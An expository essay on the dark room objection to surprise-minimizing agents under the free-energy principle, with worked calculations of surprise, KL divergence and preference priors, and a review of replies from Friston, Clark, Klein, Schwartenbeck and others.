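# The dark room problem for surprise-minimizing agents

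## What does it mean for an agent to minimize surprise?

The free-energy principle says that anything that keeps itself in existence, from a bacterium to a person, can be described as minimizing variational free energy. Roughly, this means that it avoids observations that are improbable for a thing of its kind. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed the idea in the 2000s, at first as a theory of the brain. *A free energy principle for the brain* (Friston, Kilner and Harrison, 2006) presents an early version. An organism can survive in only a few of the states that the world could put it in. A fish has to be in water, and a human body has to stay near 37 degrees. Friston proposed that creatures stay alive by keeping to the states that are probable for them, which the theory calls minimizing surprise. Researchers have since built artificial agents on the same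 principle. The dark room problem is the objection that such an agent ought to find a dark, unchanging room and stay there.

Whether the objection works depends a good deal on what "surprise" means, and its technical meaning here is quite different from the ordinary one.

### Surprise as a number

The surprise of an observation o, under a model m, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it:

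surprise = -ln p(o|m)

An observation to which the model assigns probability 1 has a surprise of 0. An observation with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.61 nats. Because surprise is logarithmic, the surprises of independent observations add up. Each flip of a fair coin has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and the results of two flips, which together have probability 0.25, have a surprise of 1.39 nats. Surprise is also called "surprisal", a name that *Novelty or Surprise?* (2013) traces to Tribus. Many writers prefer this name because it is harder to confuse with a feeling.

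Surprise depends on the agent's model, which is the m in the formula. Suppose that a fish's model gives probability 0.001 to being out of water and a person's model gives it 0.99 (the numbers are invented). The surprise of being on dry land is then 6.91 nats for the fish and 0.01 nats for the person. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (2011) adds that the fish does not have to learn which states are surprising, because being a fish already determines which states are probable.

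How surprised a person feels can differ from informational surprise in both directions. If a television screen shows static, with 100 pixels that are each black or white with equal probability, each frame has a surprise of about 69 nats, yet the viewer is bored within a minute. *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), written as a conversation between Friston, Thornton and Clark, gives an example of the opposite case. Clark, the philosopher, imagines seeing a pink elephant in the middle of the room. The sight astonishes him, but perceiving an elephant may still keep informational surprise lowest over the long run, given all the evidence available to his brain.

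Entropy is the average surprise of outcomes from a source, calculated with the source's own probabilities. It measures how unpredictable the source is. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.33. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and can be read as the extra average surprise from using the wrong model. Someone who is 90% sure of heads on every toss of a fair coin averages 1.20 nats of surprise per toss, while someone who knows the coin is fair averages 0.69. The KL divergence is the difference, 0.51. In symbols, KL[q || p] is the average, under q, of ln q - ln p. It is zero when the two distributions are the same.

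### The generative model and its free energy

An agent has no table in which to look up how probable its observations are. What it has, according to the theory, is a generative model: a probabilistic account of how hidden states of the world, and its own actions, produce what it observes. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, illustrate the idea with heat. The warmth that an agent senses is the observation, and the temperature of the source is the hidden state. Formally, and leaving actions aside, the model is a joint distribution p(o, s), which splits into p(s), the probability of each hidden state beforehand, and p(o|s), the probability of each observation if that state holds. (From here on the m drops out of the notation, but every p belongs to the agent's model.)

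To get p(o) out of this, the agent has to add up p(o|s) p(s) over every hidden state that could have produced the observation. With two hidden states that is trivial. With fifty yes-or-no features of the world there are about a thousand trillion combinations. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, give the size of this sum as the reason for turning to an approximation, and the approximation is variational free energy. The agent holds a working belief q(s), which assigns a probability to each hidden state, and computes

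F = average under q of [ln q(s) - ln p(o, s)]

Both distributions in the formula are the agent's own, and if q has a simple enough form the calculation stays manageable.

It takes two steps to see why F can never be lower than surprise. The joint probability p(o, s) equals p(s|o) times p(o), where p(s|o) is the posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule would produce from the observation. Substitute that into the formula, take out ln p(o), which does not depend on s, and the result is

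F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] - ln p(o)

The last term is the surprise. The other term is a KL divergence, which is never negative. (Since ln x is never more than x - 1, the average under q of ln(p/q) is at most the average of p/q - 1, which is at most zero. The KL divergence is minus the average of ln(p/q).) F is therefore at least the surprise, and equals it exactly when q is the posterior.

So an agent that reduces F lowers an upper bound on its surprise without having to calculate the surprise itself. In machine learning, the same quantity with its sign flipped is called the evidence lower bound. The name "free energy" comes from statistical physics, but F measures information, not heat or work.

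### Changing the belief or changing the world

Consider an agent with a thermometer that reads either "warm" or "cool", in a room with a heater. Its model gives the heater a probability of 0.1 of being on. The thermometer reads warm with probability 0.9 if the heater is on and 0.1 if it is off. (These numbers are invented too, and the example treats each reading on its own.)

Suppose the thermometer reads warm. Under the agent's model, this reading had a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the surprise is 1.71 nats. If the agent keeps its old belief that the heater is on with probability 0.1, its free energy is 2.08 nats. Updating by Bayes' rule raises that probability to 0.5 and lowers free energy to 1.71, which equals the surprise. No other belief can lower it further. But the agent can also switch the heater off. The reading then changes to cool, which has a probability of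 0.82 under the model, and once the agent updates its belief, its free energy is 0.20.

Changing the belief is perception, and flicking the switch is action. Friston, Kilner and Harrison made the same distinction in 2006, when they wrote that a system can change the distribution it encodes or change how it samples its environment. In the formula for F, perception shrinks the KL term, while action changes o and therefore the surprise. An agent that could only perceive might learn very accurately that its situation was bad, but it could not improve it. In the conversation with Thornton and Clark, Friston adds a slower route, in which learning or evolution alters the model itself.

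The same arithmetic applies to Clark's elephant. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in a million to an elephant being in the room, and the pink, elephant-shaped input has a probability of 0.5 if there is an elephant and one in a billion if there is none. Free energy is then 14.5 nats if the agent firmly believes there is an elephant and 20.7 nats if it firmly believes there is none. An agent that minimizes free energy therefore sees the elephant, but its surprise is still 14.5 nats.

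### Preferences in the form of expectations

The agent with the heater behaved as if it liked a cool room, though nobody gave it a goal. It did so only because heaters are usually off in its model, and it acted to make its observations probable.

Active inference, the framework that Friston and others use to build and model such agents, deliberately relies on this. Instead of a reward, the designer supplies a preference prior, a probability distribution over outcomes that gives high probability to those the agent should bring about. *A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation* gives the example of a woman sitting comfortably at home who does not expect to find an intruder in her kitchen. She locks the door, which helps make that expectation true.

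Sajid and colleagues turn rewards into a preference prior by exponentiating the utility of each outcome and scaling the results so that they sum to one. If one outcome has utility 2 and the other has utility 0, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Their surprises are 0.13 and 2.13, which differ by 2, just as the utilities do. Adding the same constant to both utilities doesn't change the probabilities.

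It is natural to suspect that a preference prior is a reward function under another name, and Sajid and colleagues half agree: one can read either as a version of the other. The difference they point to lies in what the agent does with it. A reward maximizer tries to spend all of its time in the best state. An agent with a preference prior tries to match a distribution, so with the numbers above it would aim for the worse outcome about 12% of the time. (They note that some reinforcement learning algorithms, which otherwise learn from reward, match distributions as well.)

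Whether "expectation" is a good word here is open to question. Lundh (2026), in a review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, objects to their idea that creatures have an "optimism bias", a belief that preferred states are more likely. Part of the worry is whether a bacterium could believe anything about likelihoods. This is partly a problem of vocabulary, since Da Costa and colleagues use "belief" to mean a probability distribution over some variable, which a creature need not think about or assent to. That seems a fair answer for bacteria, but it does not address Lundh's other worry, that prescriptions do not reduce to descriptions. The same model has to predict what the agent will observe and determine what the agent will try to observe. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston acknowledge this in a passage that Lundh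 quotes, where they explain that a generative model which only copied the outside world would leave the agent drifting along with it, so the model must also specify the conditions that the agent needs.

### Three claims that travel together

The free-energy principle, active inference and predictive processing have different subjects, and different evidence bears on each, but people who argue about surprise minimization often move between them as if they were one theory.

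The free-energy principle is about systems in general, with or without brains. One version of it, presented by Da Costa and colleagues, needs two assumptions. The first is that the system persists over the period of interest, returning to its characteristic states after a disturbance. The second is that a boundary, such as the skin, separates the system statistically from its surroundings, so that inside and outside influence each other only through that boundary. Da Costa and colleagues conclude from these assumptions that the inside of the system behaves as if it held beliefs about the outside and were minimizing free energy. It is unclear what observation could count against the principle. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports that Friston himself regards it as a mathematical construct, for which falsifiability is not an obvious goal.

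Active inference is a way to build and model agents. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, gave an early demonstration on the mountain-car problem, a standard test in which a car's engine is too weak to drive straight up a hill, so the car must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. Their agent solved the problem by minimizing free energy, with no reward signal. Later agents also plan ahead and rank their plans by a related score, expected free energy, which combines preferred outcomes with expected information gain. Active inference is also a hypothesis about what neurons compute, and this hypothesis can be false, unlike the free energy principle. However, *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* reports that some researchers complain that the hypothesis's predictions differ too little from those of rival theories for a test to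 mean much.

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain works by predicting its own sensory input and reducing the error in those predictions. *Extended active inference* credits predictive processing to Andy Clark, the closely related "predictive mind" to the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, and predictive coding, the more specific scheme for how brain areas exchange predictions and errors, to Rao and Ballard.

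Researchers disagree about how closely predictive processing, as a theory of the brain, is tied to the free-energy principle. *Learned uncertainty* treats predictive processing as an application of the principle that specifies one particular implementation. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, want to separate the principle from the view that the brain perceives by unconscious inference, which goes back to the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. On either reading, the principle could hold even if the brain theory failed, and an engineer can build an active inference agent without taking a position on how the cortex works.

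An animal that walks out of a dark room is a problem for the theory that brains only reduce prediction error, unless its proponents can explain where the error in the dark room comes from. The animal's behavior does not refute surprise minimization as a mathematical construct. If an artificial agent walks into a dark room and stays there when its designer wanted it to do something else, the design has failed, whether or not the principle behind it is correct.

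## Why would a surprise minimizer stay in a dark room?

In a dark, silent room each moment is much like the last, so an agent inside has very little to get wrong. Written out in steps, the objection is:

1. Everything that an agent does, it does to minimize its surprise.
2. A dark, unchanging room gives the agent less surprise than anywhere else it could be.
3. So the agent will go to a dark room if it can, and stay there.
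4. People and other animals don't do this.
5. So it is false that everything they do is to minimize their surprise.

*The Problems with Prediction* makes an argument of much the same form and adds that the behavior in step 3 would be fatal. A place without stimuli also has no food or mates, so creatures that sought it out would die and leave no offspring. If the first two steps are true of an artificial agent, it will go and sit in the dark regardless of what animals do.

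The argument is valid, and step 4 is hard to dispute, since people who go to bed get up again. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject step 1 or step 2. Rejecting step 1 means accepting that something besides surprise, such as a separate drive toward reward, motivates the agent. According to *The Problems with Prediction*, few predictive processing theorists are likely to want this, because much of the theory's appeal is that it explains perception and action by a single mechanism. So most of the dispute is about whether the dark room is the least surprising place (step 2).

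One argument for this, which isn't very convincing as it stands, is that any stimulus is a change from the organism's previous state and so must be at least slightly surprising, which means that less stimulation brings less surprise. But someone who has put the kettle on expects it to whistle, and would be more surprised if it didn't. Thornton gave a better argument for step 2 in his 2012 conversation with Friston and Clark, but it works only for a particular kind of agent.

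### How the objection got its name

The idea behind the objection predates the free-energy principle. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, traces it to a 1992 paper by the mathematician David Mumford, who wrote that the cortex strives for perfect prediction of the world, a state he compared to Nirvana. Mumford meant this as an observation about the brain, not a criticism of any theory.

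By 2009 the dark room had become a criticism of surprise minimization. In their paper on the mountain-car problem, Friston and colleagues report that people who first hear about the idea invariably reply, "I should just close my eyes or head for a dark room". The derivation just before this remark makes the reaction understandable. They claim that an agent has to keep to a small range of states, and argue that low entropy in its sensory signals is necessary for this, but not sufficient. They then interpret the probability of a signal as the proportion of time the agent spends receiving it. Under this interpretation, an agent can reduce the entropy of its signals to zero by receiving the same signal all the time.

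They answered that the colleagues are partly right, and that the dark room is "a nice description of going to bed". But an agent can't stay there, because there is no state in the world in which it can rest forever. Sooner or later it will become dehydrated or run low on blood sugar, which they say are surprising states.

The next exchange was about where an agent's model comes from. Thornton (2010), in *Some puzzles relating to the free-energy principle*, complained that Friston had no principle for deciding which causes a brain can represent, though he didn't mention dark rooms. Friston had suggested that systems do better when their internal structure matches that of their environment. Thornton thought this was circular, since an agent could form a matching structure only if it already had one. Friston replied in *Some free energy puzzles resolved* that the generative model and its priors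 determine which causes the brain can represent. Learning then prunes the model, and natural selection can be seen as improving its form.

Thornton was not satisfied, and in 2012 he put the dark room at the center of his case in a published conversation with colleagues that established the name "Dark-Room Problem". Speaking as the Theorist, he gives the example of arriving at a football match and finding the players all running around the edge of the pitch. This is surprising if he is watching football, but not if he is watching athletics. His surprise depends on his interpretation, so reducing surprise can't fully explain how he came to have that interpretation.

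Thornton then considers the possibility that agents don't interpret anything and simply attend to raw sensory data. The probability of an observation would then be the frequency with which the agent receives it, and nobody would have to explain where the interpretation came from. But he argues that such an agent should block out its senses altogether, or go to the nearest dark room and never move again. His opponents can say that the agent does interpret its data, but he replies that if they may choose any interpretation they like, the hypothesis becomes true by definition.

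### The street and the room

Thornton's strict version is easy to check with invented numbers. Suppose an agent on a street sees one of 100 images each time it looks, all equally often. Each image has a frequency of 0.01, so each look costs ln 100 = 4.61 nats. In a room off the street, the agent sees black 99% of the time and a flicker of light the other 1%. A black look costs 0.01 nats. A flicker costs 4.61, exactly as much as an image on the street, but flickers are rare, and the average cost of a look is

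0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 4.61 = 0.056 nats

Over 1,000 looks, the surprise adds up to about 56 nats in the room and 4,605 on the street. The average surprise per look is the entropy of each place. If the agent shuts its eyes for good, its surprise falls to zero, because an observation that never varies has a frequency of 1. Entropy can't be negative, so no busier place could have a lower average.

An evenly lit white room would suit a surprise minimizer as well as a dark one if nothing in it ever changed. Regular changes, such as a clock ticking or a lamp switching on and off every second, also cause no surprise once the agent has learned the sequence. An agent that only tracks how often the lamp is on would still average 0.69 nats of surprise per look.

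### Would hunger drive the agent out?

Most people first reply that the agent would get hungry. Friston and colleagues said more or less the same in 2009, when they mentioned dehydration and low blood sugar.

In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), the psychologists Sun and Firestone argued that this reply misses the point. They were criticizing predictive processing, particularly its ambition to explain all of mental life by the reduction of prediction error. They agree that a person in a dark room would leave to eat, but they ask why *minimizing prediction error* would make anyone leave. Hunger doesn't obviously explain it, because hunger in a dark room is highly predictable. They quote Klein, who imagines lying there with his eyes shut and predicting, "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

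In *Predictive Processing*, a letter responding to Sun and Firestone, Klein (2020) explains that the theory has this difficulty because it has "no desires, no drives, no reward signals" to work with. On an ordinary view of motivation, a hungry man can predict his hunger perfectly and still get up, because he wants it to stop. If he has only predictions, an accurate prediction of hunger leaves him no error to remove.

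Whether hunger is surprising depends on which probability the agent uses to score it. Suppose the agent's model has learned how hunger grows, and assigns a probability of 0.99 to being very hungry after a day without food. The surprise of being very hungry that evening is then 0.01 nats. If the model instead ignores the missed meals and assigns extreme hunger its probability over the whole life of that kind of creature, say 1 in 10,000, the surprise is 9.21 nats, and the agent has a strong reason to find food. Klein uses the probability of hunger given the circumstances. Friston and colleagues need something closer to the lifetime probability for their remark about dehydration to hold.

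*The Problems with Prediction* presents a more careful form of the hunger reply. Signals from inside the body, such as heart rate and glucose level, are observations too, and the objection seems to have left them out. If the brain predicts the body's normal condition, then hunger is a prediction error, and it will grow as the agent stays in the dark room. I think a narrower form of Klein's point survives this. The reply works only if the brain keeps predicting a well-fed body despite growing evidence of an empty stomach. An agent might have a prediction like that, but it wouldn't get it by learning to forecast its own sensations as accurately as possible.

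The prospect of starving doesn't obviously give the agent a reason to leave either, because a dead agent makes no observations and so adds nothing to its total surprise. A defender could answer that the free-energy principle describes only systems that keep themselves in existence, which a starved agent does not. That is a fair reason to exclude agents that starve, but it doesn't explain what makes the surviving ones get up and eat.

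### Which agents does the argument reach?

Researchers disagree about whether the dark room is a problem at all. Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, call it a misapprehension about what "surprise" means, because surprise, unlike sensory entropy, depends on a model. Klein (2018) called the problem a serious one, and Lundh quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raising the objection again in his most recent book. I suspect they disagree partly because they have different agents in mind, and at least three are worth distinguishing.

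One kind of agent minimizes sensory entropy. It acts to make its observations vary as little as possible, and it has no other expectations about what they should be. This is Thornton's agent, and the dark room argument fully applies to it. The street-and-room calculation is enough to show that it would stay in the room. Hunger wouldn't make it leave, because constant hunger has no more entropy than constant fullness.

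Another agent minimizes error under a model learned from its own history. The result is less obvious here, because an agent that grew up on the street has learned to expect the street. Suppose it has taken 1,000 looks there and seen each of the 100 images ten times. It has never seen black, but if it gave black a probability of zero, a single black look would be infinitely surprising. A common remedy is to add one to the count of every possible image, including black. Black then has a probability of 1/1,101 and each street image has 11/1,101, so the agent's first look at the dark room carries 7.00 nats of surprise, compared with 4.61 for another look at the street.

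So this agent finds the room surprising, and if it considers only its next look, it will stay outside. But the room becomes less surprising as the agent learns. Ignoring the flicker, black is as probable as any street image after ten black looks, and after a thousand its surprise is only 0.74 nats. The total surprise over those thousand looks is about 1,450 nats, compared with about 4,640 for a thousand more looks on the street. An agent that plans that far ahead and can foresee how its own model will change should therefore go in. If someone locks an agent in by accident, it will have no reason to come out after about a dozen looks.

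The argument also applies to the learner, as long as we count its surprise over the long run and not just at the next moment. This condition seems reasonable, since the 2009 derivation was itself about long-run averages. Klein's answer about hunger also works best against this agent, because the agent can learn how hunger progresses just as it learns what the room looks like.

The remaining agent minimizes surprise under expectations it was given in advance, which its experience doesn't simply overwrite. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) distinguishes agents with such expectations, which act as preferences, from agents without them. An agent without preferences reaches its lowest free energy by having an accurate picture of its surroundings, while an agent with preferences also has to bring about the outcomes it prefers.

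Friston and colleagues had already simulated an agent with expectations of this sort in their 2009 paper. The agent firmly expected to move along a Lorenz attractor, a looping path that never exactly repeats. Its world had no such motion, and anything left alone there would come to rest. The agent kept moving because at rest its sensations would have contradicted its expectations, and it acted to remove the error. When the researchers turned off its actions and let outside forces push it around, it wandered about the resting point.

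For this agent, standing still was more surprising than moving, so step 2 is false and the argument fails. But not every agent with built-in expectations would move. If the designer had given this one a firm expectation of staying at rest, it would have used the same method to stay still.

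## How do evolved expectations answer the objection?

The usual reply is that people and most other animals are agents of this last kind. They have built-in expectations about how creatures like them live, and staying in the dark permanently violates them. Friston gave the reply its standard form in the conversation that Thornton and colleagues published in 2012. He distinguished H(s), the entropy of the agent's sensations s (called o in the formulas above), from H(s|m), the average surprise of those sensations under the agent's model. Entropy here measures how much the sensations vary. In a dark room, H(s) is low for any agent, but H(s|m) is low only for an agent that evolution or development has equipped to expect the dark. An agent that expects a rich, stimulating environment will be surprised there and will leave at the first opportunity.

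Friston borrows an example that Thornton had used to show that surprise depends on interpretation. A football fan arrives at the ground and finds it empty. Nothing on the pitch moves, so his sensations have very little entropy, but they are still surprising, at least until he realizes that he has come a day early for the match.

Friston also points out that dark-room agents exist. Troglophiles, animals that live in caves, have evolved to model dark places and navigate them, so the reply rightly allows for a life in the dark. The example is weaker as evidence that expectations keep the animals there, because Friston infers their expectations from where they live and offers no separate measure. A cave is also not much like Thornton's room, where nothing happens. Clark describes the place such a species would look for as "dark (but nutrient-rich)", and cave animals move around in their surroundings.

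Schwartenbeck and colleagues, in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, rely on the same distinction and say more about where the expectations come from. Some are innate, such as an aversion to low blood sugar or dehydration, which natural selection put there. Others come from learning. These are not equally useful for getting out of a dark room. The learner in the street-and-room example soon got used to the dark. Only an expectation that survives time in the room can keep the room surprising, so the innate ones have to do most of the work. (Why an agent would hold on to such an expectation against the evidence is a further question.)

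Fisher and Hohwy (2024), in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, suggest that innate expectations can rest on evidence too. On their account, a fish's hard-wired "belief" that it belongs in water rests on evidence its species gathered over evolutionary time.

### Godfrey-Smith's version of the objection

Godfrey-Smith still objects despite this reply. In a passage from *Living on Earth* (2024) that Lundh quotes, he writes that anyone who wanted to reduce surprise would stay in a dark room and come out as little as possible. Few people find this appealing, and biologically it is a dead end. He concludes that perception and action must have some point besides reducing surprise.

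Lundh gives the standard reply and adds that models differ between individuals as well as species, so one has to work out case by case what an agent is minimizing. The human model includes a preference for light over darkness and a motivation to look around. As an example, Lundh cites an interview in which Friston says that the first thing people do on entering a dark room is turn on the lights.

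Lundh concludes that the objection "obviously does not affect the FEP". He seems right to reject the premise that a dark room is the least surprising place for a human, but it is less clear that he has answered Godfrey-Smith's conclusion, because he explains why the person leaves the room by including a preference for light in the model. Godfrey-Smith could reply that this preference is the sort of thing he meant by "more". The two agree about what a person in the dark will do, but disagree about whether the preference is part of minimizing surprise or an addition to it. Lundh ends by saying that the subject needs a much more detailed understanding of what generative models contain.

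### What the notation hides

H(s|m) looks like an ordinary entropy with a condition attached. To see what is in it, it helps to write down two distributions separately. Let f(o) be the fraction of the time that the agent actually gets observation o, and let m(o) be the probability that its model gives to o. Each occurrence of o has a surprise of -ln m(o), so over a long period

average surprise = Σ f(o) × [-ln m(o)]

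This is a cross-entropy, because the frequencies come from one distribution and the surprises from another. Now add and subtract ln f(o) inside the brackets. The sum splits in two:

average surprise = Σ f(o) × [-ln f(o)] + Σ f(o) × [ln f(o) - ln m(o)]

The first part is the entropy of what the agent actually observes, which is H(s) again. The second is the KL divergence of the agent's observations from what its model expects. In short,

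average surprise = H(f) + KL[f || m]

Isomura (2018) uses the same relation in *A Measure of Information Available for Inference* to show that average surprise under a model cannot be lower than the entropy of the input.

Moving from H(s) to H(s|m) keeps sensory entropy and adds a second term. A dark room still minimizes the first term, since its sensory entropy is zero, so an agent will leave only if the second term is large enough to outweigh this advantage.

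Some of the literature defines the quantity in a way that obscures this. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, Friston and Ping Ao define H(X|m) as the entropy of the distribution of states that characterizes the agent, and equate it with the agent's average surprise over a long time. The two are equal if the share of time the agent spends in each state matches that distribution, which amounts to assuming that the KL term is zero. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same assumption about a rabbit that eats, shelters, sleeps and mates, equating the chance of finding it asleep at any given moment with the share of its life that it spends asleep.

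The assumption is harmless for a rabbit living normally. But a rabbit shut in a dark box doesn't divide its time as the assumption requires, and the dark room problem is about such cases. Friston and Ao warn readers not to confuse H(X|m) with H(X), because a system with low entropy can still have a very high H(X|m) if it is in states that are not characteristic of the agent. That is true of the cross-entropy, but it can't be true of the entropy they defined, which doesn't depend on which states the system is actually in.

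### An agent with four places to go

Suppose an agent can be in one of four places and always knows which. Its preference prior gives a probability of 0.5 to being at home, 0.3 to foraging, 0.19 to being in company and 0.01 to being in a dark room. (The numbers are invented.) The surprise of being at home is then 0.69 nats. Foraging has 1.20, company 1.66 and the dark room 4.61. Here is how four ways of spending a life compare:

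| How the agent spends its time | Entropy of its observations | KL divergence from the prior | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the dark room | 0 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Always at home | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Divided as in the prior | 1.07 | 0 | 1.07 |
| A quarter in each place | 1.39 | 0.65 | 2.04 |

Friston is right about the dark room. Although the room has no entropy, it is the worst place for this agent to be, so the agent will leave if it starts there.

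The agent will then go home and never go out again. Its average surprise is the average of the four individual surprises, weighted by the share of time spent on each, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them, which is 0.69 for home. Every hour of foraging or company raises the average, even though the prior gives those two activities almost half of the probability together. A pure surprise minimizer with these expectations therefore stays at home instead of in a dark room, and it will starve there if there is no food.

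This difficulty doesn't come up in theories of perception. The neural network that Isomura studies receives input but cannot act on the world, so the environment fixes the entropy, and minimizing average surprise is the same as minimizing the KL term. A mobile agent can lower both terms, and staying in one place reduces the entropy to zero.

### Scoring the match instead of the surprise

Schwartenbeck and colleagues use a different score, which gives a better result. In their 2013 account, an agent chooses the plan whose likely outcomes are closest to its preferred ones, as measured by KL divergence. They call the preferred outcomes goal priors, and take them as fixed and independent of sensory input. They then split the value of a plan into two terms:

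value = -KL[likely outcomes || preferred outcomes] = entropy of likely outcomes + expected utility

The utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its probability under the goal prior, so expected utility is average surprise with the sign changed. The objective adds an entropy term, which rewards the agent for variety.

In the four-place example, dividing time in proportion to the prior probabilities now beats always staying at home, even though staying at home had the lower average surprise. Dividing time this way gives a KL divergence of 0, the best possible score, while staying at home gives 0.69. The agent therefore goes out, and it spends 1% of its time, or about 14 minutes a day, in the dark room because that room has a prior probability of 1%. Oddly, the agent would also prefer spending six hours a day in the dark room to never leaving home, since spending a quarter of its time in each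 place scores 0.65.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe minimizing this divergence as "equivalently" minimizing surprise. The example shows that the two are not equivalent, because an agent that minimizes surprise never goes out, while one that minimizes the divergence sometimes does. Minimizing the divergence does fit some everyday behavior better. Schwartenbeck and colleagues observe that people care more about variety when they buy chocolate bars than when they buy cars, and they attribute this to the chocolate bars being closer in utility. If an agent's prior gives 0.5 to each of two chocolate bars, always eating the same one has a KL divergence of 0.69. If the prior gives 0.99 to one car, always driving that car has a divergence of only 0.01, so sometimes driving a second car could reduce it very little.

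Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, show that the difference is general. They compare an evidence objective, which maximizes the average log probability of outcomes under the agent's desires, with a divergence objective, which matches the expected future to the whole distribution of desires. In a numerical test, they gave the agent a desired distribution with two humps, centered on 1 and 4, and let it adjust its expected future to suit each objective. The expected future shrank to a sharp spike at the highest point of the desired distribution under the evidence objective, but reproduced both humps almost exactly under the divergence objective.

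The evidence objective is average surprise with its sign flipped, so the spike describes an agent that never leaves its most preferred state. This result also qualifies the contrast between a reward maximizer and an agent with a preference prior. The agent with a preference prior matches a distribution only because of the entropy term. Without that term, it goes to the best state and stays there, like any reward maximizer.

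Variety can reduce reward, though. Millidge and colleagues connect the divergence objective with probability matching, which psychologists have observed in people who choose repeatedly between an option that gives a reward 90% of the time and one that gives a reward 10% of the time. Always choosing the better option would bring the most reward, but people often choose the worse one about a tenth of the time. Millidge and colleagues accept that this loses reward in simple tasks that never change, but suggest that the extra exploration may make up for it in more complicated ones.

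Researchers still disagree about where entropy belongs in the objective. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, aims to separate active inference from the free-energy principle and derives both perception and action from minimizing a divergence. His criterion for perception coincides with variational free energy, but his criterion for action differs from expected free energy by an entropy term.

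### Expectations that depend on the time

An agent could also leave the house if its expectations depended on how long it had been there. Friston suggests something like this in the 2012 conversation. He says that natural selection has exposed animals to a changing world, so their models must include wandering from one state to another. Such a model assigns probabilities to sequences of places, so an eleventh straight hour at home may be quite improbable, even if home is the most probable place at an average moment.

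Hohwy applies the idea to the dark room itself, arguing that shutting oneself away can lower free energy only for a while. The body needs food, and someone will eventually cut off the gas. More generally, the brain expects the world to keep changing, so free energy rises the longer a person stays in one state. After a long, stressful day, for example, a person may at first strongly expect that a dark, quiet room is the right place to be, but that expectation weakens with time and the person gets up.

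An example with invented numbers shows how this would work. Suppose a tired agent's model gives being in the dark room a probability that starts at 0.9 and halves every eight hours, with the rest going to being somewhere else. At first, staying has a surprise of 0.11 nats and leaving has 2.30. After eight hours, staying has risen to 0.80 and leaving has fallen to 0.60. Leaving becomes less surprising than staying after a little under seven hours, about the length of a night's sleep, which fits Friston's remark that the dark room is a good description of going to bed.

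The weak point is the halving. Time in a dark room teaches an ordinary learner to expect more darkness, which is why the learner from the street settled in. Hohwy's agent leaves because its belief in a changing world outweighs the hours in which nothing changed. Those hours are some evidence against the belief, so the agent has to hold it firmly. Losing the gas supply does change the room, so that case no longer involves the unchanging room of the objection.

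Expectations about sequences make a pure surprise minimizer leave the house, but they don't give its behavior much variety. The earlier arithmetic applies to whole days as well as to places, so if the agent can choose among several routines, its average surprise is lowest when it follows the most probable one every day.

### An agent that expects the dark

If the four places stay the same and only the prior changes, to 0.97 for the dark room and 0.01 each for home, foraging and company, the pure surprise minimizer returns to the dark room and stays there. Always sitting in the dark now has an average surprise of 0.03 nats, compared with 4.61 for always staying at home and 0.17 for dividing time in proportion to the prior.

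The KL objective hardly helps, since the agent's best plan is now to spend 97% of its time in the dark and come out for about 43 minutes a day. Millidge and colleagues note that the two objectives become identical as the desired distribution narrows to a single peak, and this prior is already close to a single peak. A pure surprise minimizer would choose the dark room even if its probability were lower than 0.97, as long as it were slightly more probable than each of the other places.

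Nothing in the theory rules out such a prior. Fisher and Hohwy stress that the expectations that drive action need not match what is good for the agent, which can "wish for doom and gloom" and then act to make the wish come true. In their view, the world limits the agent. Someone who expects to be holding a cup of coffee will keep having a prediction error if no coffee is available. However, a firm expectation of sitting in the dark is unusually easy to satisfy. For most animals the limit would come later, when the food ran out and they died, and selection would then remove the expectation.

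The reply defeats the dark room argument as a general argument. The argument's second step was that a dark, unchanging room is less surprising than anywhere else, and for an agent with the first prior that is false by a wide margin. But both agents in the example minimize surprise equally well, and one of them stays in the dark room. They differ in the four numbers that make up their priors, which the reply takes as given. The reply also assumes that these numbers stay fixed while the agent gathers evidence against them. And an agent with a fixed prior over places needs the extra entropy term to do more than stay at home.

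Summing up the 2012 conversation, Clark says that the dark room is not an attractor (a state that behavior settles into) for creatures like us, and that what then needs explaining is how we became such creatures. Friston's answer is that models compete and those with the lowest free energy survive. Clark agrees that such creatures will come to populate the world, but he doubts that every important feature of their minds reflects free energy minimization.

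An artificial agent has no evolved expectations, so the dark room problem can return if nobody specifies what the agent should expect. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent that, in one phase of its training, prefers whatever its own model of the world predicts with confidence. Under the conventional rule of minimizing expected free energy, this agent would choose the actions from which it expects to learn least and would stay in the part of its environment that it finds most predictable. The paper identifies this as the dark room problem and addresses it by adjusting a scaling parameter so that the agent picks actions it expects to improve its model.

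## Why does the agent act instead of changing its expectations?

A woman who expects to be well fed and finds she is hungry can remove the mismatch by eating or by no longer expecting to be well fed. The standard reply to the dark room problem depends on her eating, but she could lower her surprise either way.

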